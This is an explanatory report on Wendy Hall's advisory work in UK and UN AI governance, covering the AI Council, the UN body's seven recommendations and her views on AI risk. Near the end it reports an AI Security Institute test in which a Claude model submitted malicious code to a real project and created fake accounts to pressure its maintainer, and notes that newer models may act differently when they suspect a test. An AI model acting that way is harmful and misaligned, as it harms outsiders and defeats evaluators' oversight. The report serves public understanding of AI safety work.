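# Wendy Hall and the International Governance of AI

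## How did Wendy Hall come to advise governments on AI?

Dame Wendy Hall (born 1952) is a British computer scientist and Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton who has advised governments on artificial intelligence since 2017. She trained as a mathematician and joined Southampton's new computer science group in 1984. Her team there built Microcosm, an early hypermedia system that let readers follow links between text, pictures and other media. Microcosm predates the World Wide Web, and it kept its links in a separate database instead of writing them into the documents. In 2006 she became a founding director of a joint initiative between Southampton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, alongside the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, and two others. The initiative helped establish web science, the study of how technology and society together shape the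 web.

AI governance means the laws, standards, regulatory guidance, institutions and agreements through which people steer how AI is made and used. Hall has advised on it, first for the British government and later at the United Nations, and her influence has depended on whether ministers and officials chose to listen.

### From the web to its rules

Studying the web as a social system soon raises the question of who sets its rules, since the network crosses borders and no state owns it. In 2014 Hall joined the Global Commission on Internet Governance, an international panel led by the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, which published its final report, *One Internet*, in 2016. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, she had already been a founding member of the European Research Council, sat on the British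 prime minister's science council and chaired a European Commission advisory group on information technology from 2010 to 2012.

In 2021 she and her Southampton colleague Kieron O'Hara published *Four Internets*. They argue that the internet is technically one network, because machines everywhere use the same protocols, but that several powers are pulling it in different political directions. The engineers of Silicon Valley built it to be open, with information flowing freely. The European Union regulates it to make it civil and respectful of privacy. Washington's commercial model lets the owners of platforms and data profit from them, while Beijing expects the state to watch over the network to maintain social order. The book treats Russia as a spoiler that exploits the openness of others without offering a model anyone could copy. None of the four models looks likely to drive out the rest,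 so they have to coexist on shared infrastructure.

Hall divides the world in much the same way when she writes about AI regulation. In *AI- how we got here*, Hall (2025) describes an EU law that builds on the bloc's data protection rules, Chinese AI laws that take a very different approach to content, and an American executive order that relied on the large technology companies to regulate themselves. Her first government work on AI came four years before the book and began with a different purpose.

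### The 2017 review

The UK government (2017) announced an independent review of the AI industry in its Digital Strategy in March 2017 and published the result on 15 October. Trendall (2017) reported in *Government urged to create dedicated AI programme for public sector* that the business secretary, Greg Clark, and the culture secretary, Karen Bradley, commissioned it. Hall wrote the review, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, with Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech. "This was all about economic growth and job creation," Hall later said.

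The review made 18 recommendations, most of them about skills, data and institutions. On skills, Hall and Pesenti wanted industry-funded master's courses, more doctoral places and a fellowship to attract researchers from abroad. On data, they proposed "data trusts", arrangements in which organisations that hold valuable data agree on each party's rights and duties before sharing it. They also wanted to make the Alan Turing Institute in London the national institute for AI, set up a programme to help public bodies use the technology, and create a council to bring industry, universities and government together. One proposal touched on accountability by recommending guidance on how organisations should explain decisions that AI systems make.

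The UK government responded in April 2018 with the *AI Sector Deal*, an agreement with industry. Hall and Pesenti, the independent reviewers, signed its foreword alongside two secretaries of state. The deal promised at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025 and a master's programme with an initial intake of 200 students a year. It also created the AI Council to advise, the Office for AI to carry out the strategy from inside government, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look after the ethical use of data.

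How much money came with it? Hall speaks of "a billion-dollar investment in AI by the government". The deal itself put the package at up to £0.95 billion, or about $1.3 billion at the exchange rate of the time, so the size she gives is about right, if anything a little low. Her description of who paid is too generous. Up to £603 million of the total was new money, but it came from government, industry and universities together, and up to £342 million came out of existing budgets. When the UK government (2018) announced the deal, it counted almost £300 million of private investment and a little over £300 million of newly allocated public funding for research. Fresh government money therefore made up roughly a third of the headline figure. (A further £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles stood outside the total.)

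### The AI Council

The deal's timetable called for the AI Council to meet by mid-2018, but the council did not start work until 2019. Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the technology company CogX, chaired it. The other members came from universities, public bodies and companies such as DeepMind, Mastercard and BT, and they served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Hall joined as the government's AI skills champion, a title that dates from 2018, according to Research Live's *Dame Wendy Hall named chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*.

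The AI Council had little power. The Sector Deal had spoken of a council that would "oversee implementation" and receive regular reports from the Office for AI. The UK government's official description, *AI Council*, gives it a more modest role, as a non-statutory committee of independent experts that gave advice and "high-level leadership" to the field. No law obliged ministers to consult it or reply. Its three areas of work were public understanding of AI, skills, and safe and fair ways of sharing data. The work on public understanding included "tackling negative perceptions" of AI, so the council was meant to promote the technology as well as give advice.

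In practice, officials presented their plans and members commented on them. According to the minutes of the 26 April 2023 meeting (AI Council, 2023), the AI minister thanked members for their help with the government's white paper on AI regulation, published the month before. Members then discussed how the government might monitor the new rules, and an official told them about a new Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The members offered the taskforce their support.

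The council's most visible product was its AI Roadmap of January 2021. According to the University of Southampton's *Dame Wendy Hall welcomes new UK AI Council Roadmap* (2021), it made 16 recommendations in four areas: research and innovation; skills and diversity; data, infrastructure and public trust; and adoption across the economy. Above all, it called for a national AI strategy, with investment growing over a decade and beyond. Hall contributed as a council member and as skills champion, and at the launch she singled out skills and diversity as the area where the country had to keep its "foot firmly on the accelerator".

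The government published a ten-year National AI Strategy in September 2021. The council had asked for a long-term national strategy that January, so it probably had some real influence, but how much is hard to tell. Ministers later said that its advice had played a key role, and Hall has said that the council advised on the strategy while the Office for AI developed it. These accounts come from people involved in the work, and the ministers were speaking as they closed the council, when they were likely to praise it.

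### The closure, and Hall's evidence to the Lords

The council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, with Hall present. Blake Bower, a director at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told members that the department would move to a "more flexible structure" and call on outside experts as needed, according to the meeting's minutes (AI Council, 2023). The UK government confirmed the change publicly on 7 July in a short notice, *AI Council* (2023), explaining that members' terms, fixed at up to three years, were coming to an end. A wider group of advisers would replace the council, cover other technologies as well as AI, and complement the new taskforce. That October, Paul Scully, a minister in the department, gave Parliament the same explanation and added that the change would make the advice more diverse (Scully, 2023, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*).

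The expiry of terms explains why particular members left, but not why ministers appointed no successors. The council was founded in 2019 and had already outlasted a single three-year term. A better clue is the government's promise, in its March white paper, to review the council's role. Ministers had decided that they wanted advice in another form, as their attention was moving to the most capable new models.

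Hall described that shift on 17 October 2023 to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Asked whether the 2021 strategy was still relevant, she replied, "I could not tell you whether there is a functioning AI strategy" (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said there was one on the web, but with the council gone she had no official role and learned what the government was doing mainly from the press. She thought she was still the national skills champion, though nobody had told her either way. The pool of experts that was to replace the council had been quiet since the summer.

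Hall was complaining more about the lack of attention to the strategy than about the strategy itself, which she called good and still "incredibly relevant". She credited the national research funder with continuing to pay for doctoral training, and told the peers that "it is not like everything has stopped". But she worried that safety work on the newest models, and preparations for the summit that Britain was about to host at Bletchley Park, had crowded out skills, education and adoption by business. She cited an international index of AI readiness, in which Singapore had just pushed Britain from third place to fourth, as a sign that the country was slipping. A drop of one place is weak evidence, and Hall said when she cited it that she hated league tables.

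She also defended the council's record. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, she said, members had raised large language models with the government and had plans for a British capability in them. They had written to a minister, George Freeman as she remembered it, but the letter was private and she would not disclose its contents, so outsiders cannot judge how good the warning was. She wanted a new council with a broad remit, able to "hold the Government's feet to the fire". She acknowledged her interest as a former member ("I would say that, of course") and added that different people could sit on the new council. Ministers, she argued, get better advice from a standing group whose members they come to know over several years than from a list of names to ring when needed.

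Hall's national and international posts were close together but did not overlap. The AI Council held its last meeting in June 2023, and the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, to which she was appointed that year, was formed in October. When she spoke to the Lords in mid-October, she still described the UN as "pulling its advisory board together". She told the peers that Britain could not settle global governance by itself but could lead the debate about it.

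### Posts outside government

For most of the AI Council's existence, Hall also chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, which funds the institute, appointed her for three years from 1 June 2020. Dame Julie Maxton succeeded her in October, according to the foundation's announcement, *Dame Julie Maxton appointed as Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. The announcement gives no year, but it must have been 2023, because the text mentions an honour that Maxton received in 2023 and quotes Francine Bennett as interim director, a post Bennett was due to hand over in June 2024 (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). Hall therefore seems to have stayed about four months beyond her original term.

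Hall now also holds a different kind of council post, as chair of the International Ambassadors Council of Responsible AI UK, a research programme run from her own university with £35 million of public research money. Responsible AI UK (2025) announced the council on 8 December 2025, but its *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts the launch in October. A September 2024 press item listed by Responsible AI UK (2026) already calls her the ambassadors' chair.

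The council's stated purposes are to build an international network, share good practice and advise governments and industry on responsible AI. Its members include the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in China and Linda Bonyo, who founded a digital law organisation working on AI policy in Africa. At the first sessions, participants from China, Australia, the United States and India agreed to look for "apolitical niches" and to make different countries' frameworks work together without making them uniform. The council arranged an invitation-only workshop for 21 February 2026 at the University of Southampton's Delhi campus, with Hall as a keynote speaker. Unlike the AI Council, it has no minister to advise directly. So far the documents show it holding meetings and recruiting, with white papers planned for later.

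## What did the UN advisory body recommend, and what was Hall's part?

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed the advisory body in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He convened it on 26 October 2023, with Hall as a member, and gave it about a year to study how countries might govern AI together. The members published seven recommendations in September 2024 in *Governing AI for Humanity*, none of which would create a regulator.

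### The members

Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, co-chaired the body. The other members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included experts from Russia and China. All of them served in a personal capacity, so a Singaporean official or a Microsoft executive did not formally represent their government or company.

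The advisory body's final count was 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Other sources give different numbers because the plan grew. An early UN page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, gave the size as "up to 32 experts", which is why the University of Southampton's *UN appoint celebrated Southampton scientist Dame Wendy Hall to new AI body* (2023) reports that Hall was joining 31 others. Hall's own figure of 38 comes from the terms of reference, which provided for 38 members plus a secretary who was also a member.

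The university also gave a lower number of nominees, 1,800 from 128 countries. A UN slide presentation gives that figure for the August 2023 public call for experts. Guterres also took nominations from member states, which the higher total may include, but the UN did not explain the difference.

Responsible AI UK described Hall as the only British expert on the body. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* is consistent with that claim but cannot confirm it, because it lists members' posts and not their nationalities. Hall is the only member listed with a British employer. Two others had British ties. Jaan Tallinn co-founded a research centre in Cambridge, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, was a visiting researcher at Liverpool.

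### A year of meetings

The members met in person in New York in December 2023, Geneva in March 2024 and Singapore in May. They also held more than 40 working-group meetings, according to the United Nations' slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*. They had to write quickly, and their interim report came out on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after the launch. The law professor David Kaye remarked on this pace in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024).

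The interim report set out five principles. AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop alongside data governance, involve all countries and many kinds of organisation, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The members also named seven functions that international institutions might perform, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). These ranged from scanning for new risks, which needs little authority, to holding states and companies to agreed norms, which needs a great deal.

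The members then asked for comments and received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. They also discussed single subjects, such as education, agriculture and military security, with more than 500 experts in 18 "deep dives" (the annex to the final report lists 19), and held more than 40 consultations and briefings with governments, UN agencies and others.

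In May 2024, the UN technology envoy's office surveyed 348 experts in 68 countries about AI risks for the advisory body. Of these, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Damage to the reliability of information worried the most people (78 per cent), followed by states' use of AI in war (75 per cent) and inequality in who controls the technology (74 per cent). Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about AI systems acting on their own in ways nobody intended. Average concern about that risk was higher outside the UN's Western group of countries than inside it (3.28 against 2.95 on a five-point scale). The envoy's office invited people through its own contacts, those of the body's members, and referrals, so the percentages describe a well-connected network rather than AI experts in general.

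A second survey, on benefits, had about 120 respondents and closed on 21 August 2024, ten days before the final report was due. In richer countries, 46 per cent thought AI was likely to bring major progress within three years on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 aims for 2030. Only 21 per cent of those who knew conditions in poorer countries expected the same there.

### Who had a seat elsewhere

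To show why the UN should be involved, the members checked which states took part in a sample of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Two were the AI principles of the G20 and of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The others were a statement by G7 ministers, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

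Seven states had joined all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 had joined some, and 118 had joined none. Of those 118, 48 were in Africa, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe.

The first of these numbers is less striking than it looks, because only the seven members of the G7 could sign the G7 statement, so no other state could have scored seven out of seven. The 118 is better evidence of exclusion, although it too depends on how the members counted. They left out regional agreements and UN instruments such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and gave states no credit for belonging to the European Union or the African Union. Even so, these choices do not easily explain why 48 of 54 African states have no part in any of the seven.

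### The seven recommendations

The members thought existing arrangements fell short because many countries had no say in them, the separate initiatives did not fit together, and promises seldom led to action.

The advisory body's first recommendation was an international scientific panel. Governments know much less about AI than the companies that build it, and the members worried that commercial interests were steering research as more of it moved into those companies. The panel's 30 to 50 unpaid experts, nominated by states or by themselves, would publish a yearly report on what AI can do and what risks it carries, quarterly digests on uses of AI in international development, and special reports when new dangers appeared. The members modeled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which mainly assesses other people's research, but they did not want an exact copy.

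The second was a policy dialogue, to give the 118 absent states a place to talk. It would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. Governments would compare their approaches in one part of each session, and companies and civil society groups would contribute in another. States could also report serious AI incidents if they chose to. The members did not want the dialogue to lead to global governance of every aspect of AI, which they called "impossible and undesirable". (The General Assembly established both the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, according to the United Nations.)

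The next recommendation was a standards exchange. The main international standards bodies had 3 AI standards between them in 2018 and 117 by June 2024, but they had not agreed on definitions of basic terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". Small firms in developing countries complained that inconsistent standards raised their costs. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, let the standards bodies debate them with companies and civil society, and identify what was missing, but the UN would not write standards itself.

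Three recommendations dealt with sharing the benefits. A capacity development network would link training centres around the world, ideally one or two in each region. The centres would teach public officials how to govern AI, and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to computing power, data and places to test their systems. To show the need, the members noted that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country. They admitted in a footnote that this is a rough measure, since most of those clusters lack the chips that advanced AI requires.

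A global fund for AI would help pay for the network and for shared computing, datasets and models. The aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide", but the members avoided promising poor countries the computing power that even rich ones struggle to buy. A modest fund could, for example, pay to train small models that advise farmers in their own language. An independent board would run the fund, and governments and companies would donate money and services.

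The members estimated that the new fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, which was less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. For comparison, they described the UN's existing Joint SDG Fund, which raised $57.7 million in 2023, less than a sixth of the new fund's minimum. Companies had given the Joint SDG Fund only $83,155 in total since 2017.

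The advisory body also proposed a global AI data framework because large parts of the world produce little of the data used to train AI. In health care, about half the leading datasets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. A UN agency, perhaps the one that drafts model laws for international trade, would start work on common definitions, standards for recording where training data comes from, and model contracts for sharing it across borders. The framework would create no new legal rights over data, and its results would not have to be binding.

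Finally, the members recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. Dozens of UN agencies already dealt with AI within their own fields, but none was responsible for the whole subject. The office, which the members described as the "glue", would support the other six proposals, advise the Secretary-General and help the agencies work together, partly with staff on loan from them.

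### Why there was no agency

The advisory body's terms of reference allowed its final report to include detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI. The members considered an agency that could monitor AI systems, verify compliance and enforce rules, but decided not to propose one "currently".

Their reasons were mostly practical. They concluded from the consultations that nobody had yet made the case for such powers, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Enforcement would also require treaty obligations, which did not exist. They preferred proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

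The obvious model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, did not fit well either. It depends on states accepting inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials, cost a lot and are hard to hide, but the members expected AI weapons to be cheap and easy to hide. Companies also hold many of the most powerful AI systems, while states control most nuclear material.

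The members named developments that could justify an agency later: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". An agency might then set safety norms, watch for systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents and coordinate emergency responses. Until then, the scientific panel could commission research on whether these developments were near.

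The members warned in the UN report that AI moves so fast that a response that starts after a threat appears may come too late. But they proposed to keep watch and let member states decide when to respond, and they gave no measurable test for any of the three developments. States usually take years to negotiate a treaty and set up an inspectorate, so a warning from the panel would have to come very early to be useful.

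### Objections

During the consultations, some international and civil society organisations had asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". They did not get one. The members themselves complained that compliance with existing AI principles "rests on voluntarism", and then proposed a dialogue where states report incidents voluntarily and a data framework built on model contracts. (They were firmer about weapons, where they backed the call for states to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.)

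They answered that states need a shared understanding of the science before they will accept common rules, and that bodies can have influence without a treaty. They cited the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. Countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. The example is fair, but the task force reviews how well its members comply, and none of the UN body's seven recommendations includes such a review.

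Another objection is that at least five of the 39 members worked for technology companies (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and the start-up Collinear AI). One of them was co-chair, and the terms of reference required the body to respect "industry prerogatives". The members argued that companies hold much of the expertise in AI and much of the control over it, and that governance should involve them without being captured by them. In the UN report, the members also criticise the concentration of power in a handful of firms and warn against leaving AI to the market. It is impossible to tell whether the report would have gone further without those five members, because it does not record who argued for what.

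The wording on agreement makes this harder still. The UN report represents "a majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. The members affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". This let people from Washington, Beijing and Moscow put their names to one document, but readers can't tell which recommendations had everyone's support and which had only a majority's, because the text contains no votes or dissenting opinions.

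### What can be traced to Hall

The UN report does not attribute any passage to Hall or any other member. Where views differed, it refers only to "some Advisory Body members". Her university's partners called her a "key contributor", and she may well have been, but we can't check this from the report. Her influence may show in the proposal for data trusts, which appears in both her 2017 review and the global data framework. But many other people had proposed data-sharing schemes by then, so this shows only that she already favoured the idea.

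Her public work for the body is easier to follow. In February 2024 she and Ben Hawes, a technology policy consultant, published *Making AI work for everyone* (Hall and Hawes, 2024), a position paper urging people to read the interim report and respond by 31 March. They argued that the UN's effort stood out because its membership included Russia and China and because it was determined not to exclude the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries with little part in most AI governance forums. They took this commitment to cover poorer and excluded people in rich countries too. They thought British debate about AI had focused so much on preventing harm that it risked neglecting the equally important task of using AI to benefit people.

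Hall and Hawes also hoped that the final report would contain detailed recommendations for a new international agency, depending on the responses and the options that emerged. The report, published seven months later, did not contain them. Hall returned to the idea of an agency in 2026.

In a talk shortly before the report's publication, Hall called current efforts at global AI governance "insufficient" and said the world "desperately" needed an approach that would benefit more than the few leading nations, according to the NIHR Southampton Biomedical Research Centre's *AI risks left unchecked, Regius Professor warns* (2024). She said she hoped the report would at least "stimulate meaningful conversations and debate about global governance".

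The Southampton centre and Responsible AI UK quoted Hall alongside a loose summary of the recommendations. They described a dialogue "among the major nations developing AI" and a standards charter "that establishes regulation", but the advisory body had proposed a dialogue for all countries and a standards exchange with no regulatory power. Neither phrase is presented as a quotation from Hall.

On 22 October 2024 she presented the seven recommendations in an online lecture for the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien), with George Metakides of the Digital Enlightenment Forum as moderator. The abstract, in TU Wien's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), described "light institutional mechanisms" to complement existing efforts. Much of the sentence containing that phrase matches the United Nations press release on the report almost word for word, so the abstract is better evidence of the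 body's agreed position than of Hall's own views.

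## What has Hall said about AI risk, the AI summits and the countries left out?

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, within a week of the UN advisory body's launch. The organisers confined it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Public debate that year had turned to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Hall welcomed the summit but thought its subject and guest list were too narrow.

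### The Bletchley summit

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part in the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that frontier AI carries shared risks and promised to study them together. They also welcomed a state-of-the-science report led by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

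The most concrete result came on the second day, when some of the governments and the main AI companies agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do this testing. The companies' commitments were voluntary, and several participants thought they would eventually need a legal basis. Some suggested that governments might treat a model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe.

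British officials said they chose frontier AI because existing forums mostly dealt with other questions or consisted of rich countries, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nine of the countries at Bletchley belonged to none of the three main groupings (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI): China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The organisers had not invited most of the civil society organisations that came to London for the summit, so those groups met at the British Library instead.

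Hall does not seem to have been at Bletchley Park either. In *After the Summit* that December, Hawes and Hall (2023) praised the events that other people had organised around the summit, and Hall mentioned taking part in one of them, a Royal Society working group on cooperation between India and Britain. The Web Science Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) places her at "the AI Safety Summits" without naming them, and Paris is the only one it separately records her attending.

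### What she thought of it

Hawes and Hall judged the summit "more of a success than many people thought it could be". The organisers had put it together quickly and persuaded countries well beyond the wealthy democracies to sign a common text. Britain had gained a safety institute that American institutions had promised to work with. Hawes and Hall admitted that the commitments were broad and would mean little without much more work. Surprisingly, they did not discuss the testing plan, which placed greater demands on the companies than anything in the declaration.

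Their main criticism was that the summit had concentrated on long-term risks at the expense of harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. They thought it reasonable to suspect the large technology companies of having influenced that choice, because such companies had a history of playing down known risks and heading off regulation. But they also gave the organisers a defence. No other forum was about to start joint work on long-term risk, and they saw no obvious sign that this work had held back cooperation on present harms. (They were writing only a month later, so there had been little time for any such effect to appear.)

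Hawes and Hall found the guest list harder to defend. Human rights groups and people who could speak for the poor had mostly been absent. Hawes and Hall wanted later meetings to include them, along with social scientists, and wanted help for governments that could not afford many AI specialists. They also suggested that countries work out together which questions international bodies already covered, which they missed, and whose interests had no influence. They thought this would be "more powerful than appeals to the principle" of inclusion. The following year, the UN advisory body did part of this work by counting the states left out of existing initiatives.

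Hall also wrote about Bletchley for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, with Trisha Ray, a fellow there. The University of Southampton's reprint, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, doesn't attribute any passage to Hall alone, so its opinions belong to both of them. They are close to those in *After the Summit*, but more critical of the guest list. Hall and Ray thought it remarkable that eight low- and middle-income countries had taken part, but they called the Global South's representation outside the government delegations "middling at best", while European and American research institutions, often with funding from technology companies, were heavily represented. They blamed the process, because guests from outside government learned that they had a place a month or less beforehand, when a British visa took three weeks on average and money for travel was hard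 to find.

In the article, Hall and Ray also suspected that the summit focused on distant, "nebulous" risks because governments could unite around these more easily than around misinformation or copyright, on which they disagree. Hall and Ray thought the companies' involvement was useful, because no rules would work without it, but that it also drew attention away from more immediate problems.

### How seriously she takes existential risk

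Hall gave her fullest account of existential risk at the Royal Society on 29 January 2025. She said generative AI was "never going to be an existential threat in terms of going rogue", but that the technology could become one as it evolved. She thought technology companies had exaggerated the danger in 2023 and the media had then frightened people with it. Because later systems might be dangerous, she supported the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). She wanted it to look beyond American models and hoped it was testing Chinese ones too.

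Others shared her view of the models of the time. CSIS reported that the delegates at Bletchley considered existing systems fairly easy to control and did not think they posed an existential risk. In an interview with Mark Matthews, published in *Conversations with Trailblazing Women* (Poughia, 2025), Hall called generative AI "nothing to be frightened of" and said it was not clever enough to take over. The interview appeared in June 2025, but she probably gave it a year or more earlier, because she refers to Joe Biden's dealings with technology companies as current.

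She was harder on Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's models. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began warning publicly about AI. Hall felt that this "was not the right thing to say" and that it had fed a dangerous rhetoric, though she understood that he wanted to speak without the constraints of working for a large company. She added that he had since tempered his remarks. But a month before her talk, Hinton had told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI leading to human extinction within 30 years, up from his earlier estimate of 10 per cent.

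Hinton argues that people have almost no experience of controlling anything more intelligent than themselves. A capable system would have a reason to seek more control, because control helps with most goals. If he is right, waiting for clear evidence is risky, since the evidence may come from a system that people can no longer correct. Hall does not really answer this argument. She objects to the effect of such warnings on the public and thinks the dangerous systems are further off than he does.

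Her distinction between generative AI and the systems that might come later has also become harder to maintain. Developers build today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, largely by giving generative models tools and training them to act. In July 2026, during a test by the AI Security Institute, one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute's researchers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the account the institute published in October, reported that no harm resulted.

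When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often. But when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

This incident came nowhere near causing human extinction, and it happened with protections removed. But it shows a generative model harming outsiders through actions it could recognise as harmful, which is hard to reconcile with the word "never" in Hall's talk. It also supports her case for a public institute that looks for such behaviour, provided the institute can contain its own tests.

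### What she has said since

On 14 April 2026, Hall told a House of Commons committee that AI companies "cry wolf all the time". Her example was Anthropic's announcement that a new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release, which reminded her of OpenAI's similar statement about a GPT model in February 2019. She accepted that there was some real caution in it but also saw "a huge element of hype" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The companies seemed to want to sell their products while warning of an existential threat. The Oxford academics Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) drew a similar lesson from such warnings in October. In *AI’s existential crisis*, they argued that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth.

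Hall was partly right about Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding them. The company therefore had reason to be cautious, although its caution was also good marketing.

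She told the committee that "we still have time" to develop ways to measure AI's dangers, because the technology was moving more slowly than Silicon Valley claimed. She said that companies could meanwhile release anything to the public, as if "running an experiment that we cannot undo", and that nobody tested the products. Her claim about testing overstates the problem, since the main companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models, although the agreement was voluntary. She wanted Britain to build an AI assurance industry, which would test and evaluate products before their release. She also thought people had a right to know whether a video or a voice came from a machine.

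Her tone had changed by June, when she debated Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, and put the chance of reaching it by 2030 at 50 per cent. In Hassabis and Hall's *The Future of AI* (2026), a machine-made transcript that sometimes confuses the speakers, Hall doubted his date but said that if he was right, the world had four years to settle global governance. She expected software would "inevitably" start deciding to do things on its own, and recalled Stephen Hawking's warning in 2014 that machines cleverer than people could end the human race. (The transcript gives these words to Hassabis, but the speaker mentions having served on the UN advisory body, so they must be Hall's.) It also seems to be Hall who said that Mythos, a model she had used as an example of hype two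 months earlier, was the tipping point in persuading the American government to start evaluating new models.

They still disagreed about timing, but this made little difference to what they wanted governments to do. Hassabis said he would be glad of ten years instead of four, but that work on governance had to begin either way. He was most worried about people misusing AI to cause biological harm, and about keeping increasingly independent systems within the limits people set.

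Hall has been president of the British Science Association, an honorary post that lasts a year, since September 2026. The University of Southampton's *Dame Wendy Hall appointed President of the British Science Association* (2026) quotes her as planning to use the post to talk about the need for education in AI and web science. She was due to give her presidential address at the British Science Festival in Southampton, as a conversation with Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor. The festival's *Future AI* lists the event for 19 September and includes the question of who AI is for, but there seems to be no published record of what Hall said.

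### China, the Global South and everyone else

Hall argues for including China mainly on practical grounds. China builds some of the best models and has its own AI laws, so an agreement without it would leave out much of what the agreement was meant to govern. At the Royal Society she added that China was giving other countries money and help with AI through its Belt and Road programme of overseas investment, and was outpacing Western efforts in some areas. If Western governments offer poorer countries nothing, those countries may adopt Chinese technology and, with it, Chinese rules.

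She went further in the Commons, saying that China was "acting as the good guy" because it supported the UN's plans and published many of its models openly, while the American government rejected regulation. When an MP asked what she meant, she agreed that China also used AI for military purposes. In the debate with Hassabis, she said that China "would love to run" any new international body. That makes its support for global governance look less selfless, though rivals can still keep an agreement that benefits them both.

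Hall wants Chinese models tested for the same reason. She told the MPs that she would like her students to use an open Chinese model but that British research security rules would not allow it. She compared this to a rule that people may buy only American medicines, even if a Chinese one cured cancer. The comparison is imperfect, because regulators check that foreign medicines are safe, but no regulator does the same for AI models. Testing would at least give universities a better reason to accept or refuse a model than its country of origin.

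Hall wants the Global South to have practical capacity as well as a place in meetings. The UN report proposed training centres and a fund, and she has since become interested in small language models, which organisations can run themselves. She told the MPs that India and others were developing them so that a local council, for example, could use AI without buying into a large company's platform.

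She makes a similar argument about people inside rich countries. According to the University of Southampton's summary of her talk at an alumni event, AI must not be left to the engineers and large companies that build it. The wording is the university's, but it fits what she told the MPs about training people in every sector to help their own organisations adopt AI. She was fairly optimistic in the talk and described AI as "part of the team".

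Critics of such broad participation can reply that a few capable states would agree faster. Hassabis once encouraged Britain, France and Canada to form a group, because he considered them the strongest in AI research after the two superpowers and thought they could be a moderating force between the two. He said it "didn't quite happen", for political and other reasons, but he still saw an opportunity. The Bletchley summit offers some support for the idea, since all 28 countries agreed to a general declaration but the plan to test models came from a smaller group of governments working with the companies.

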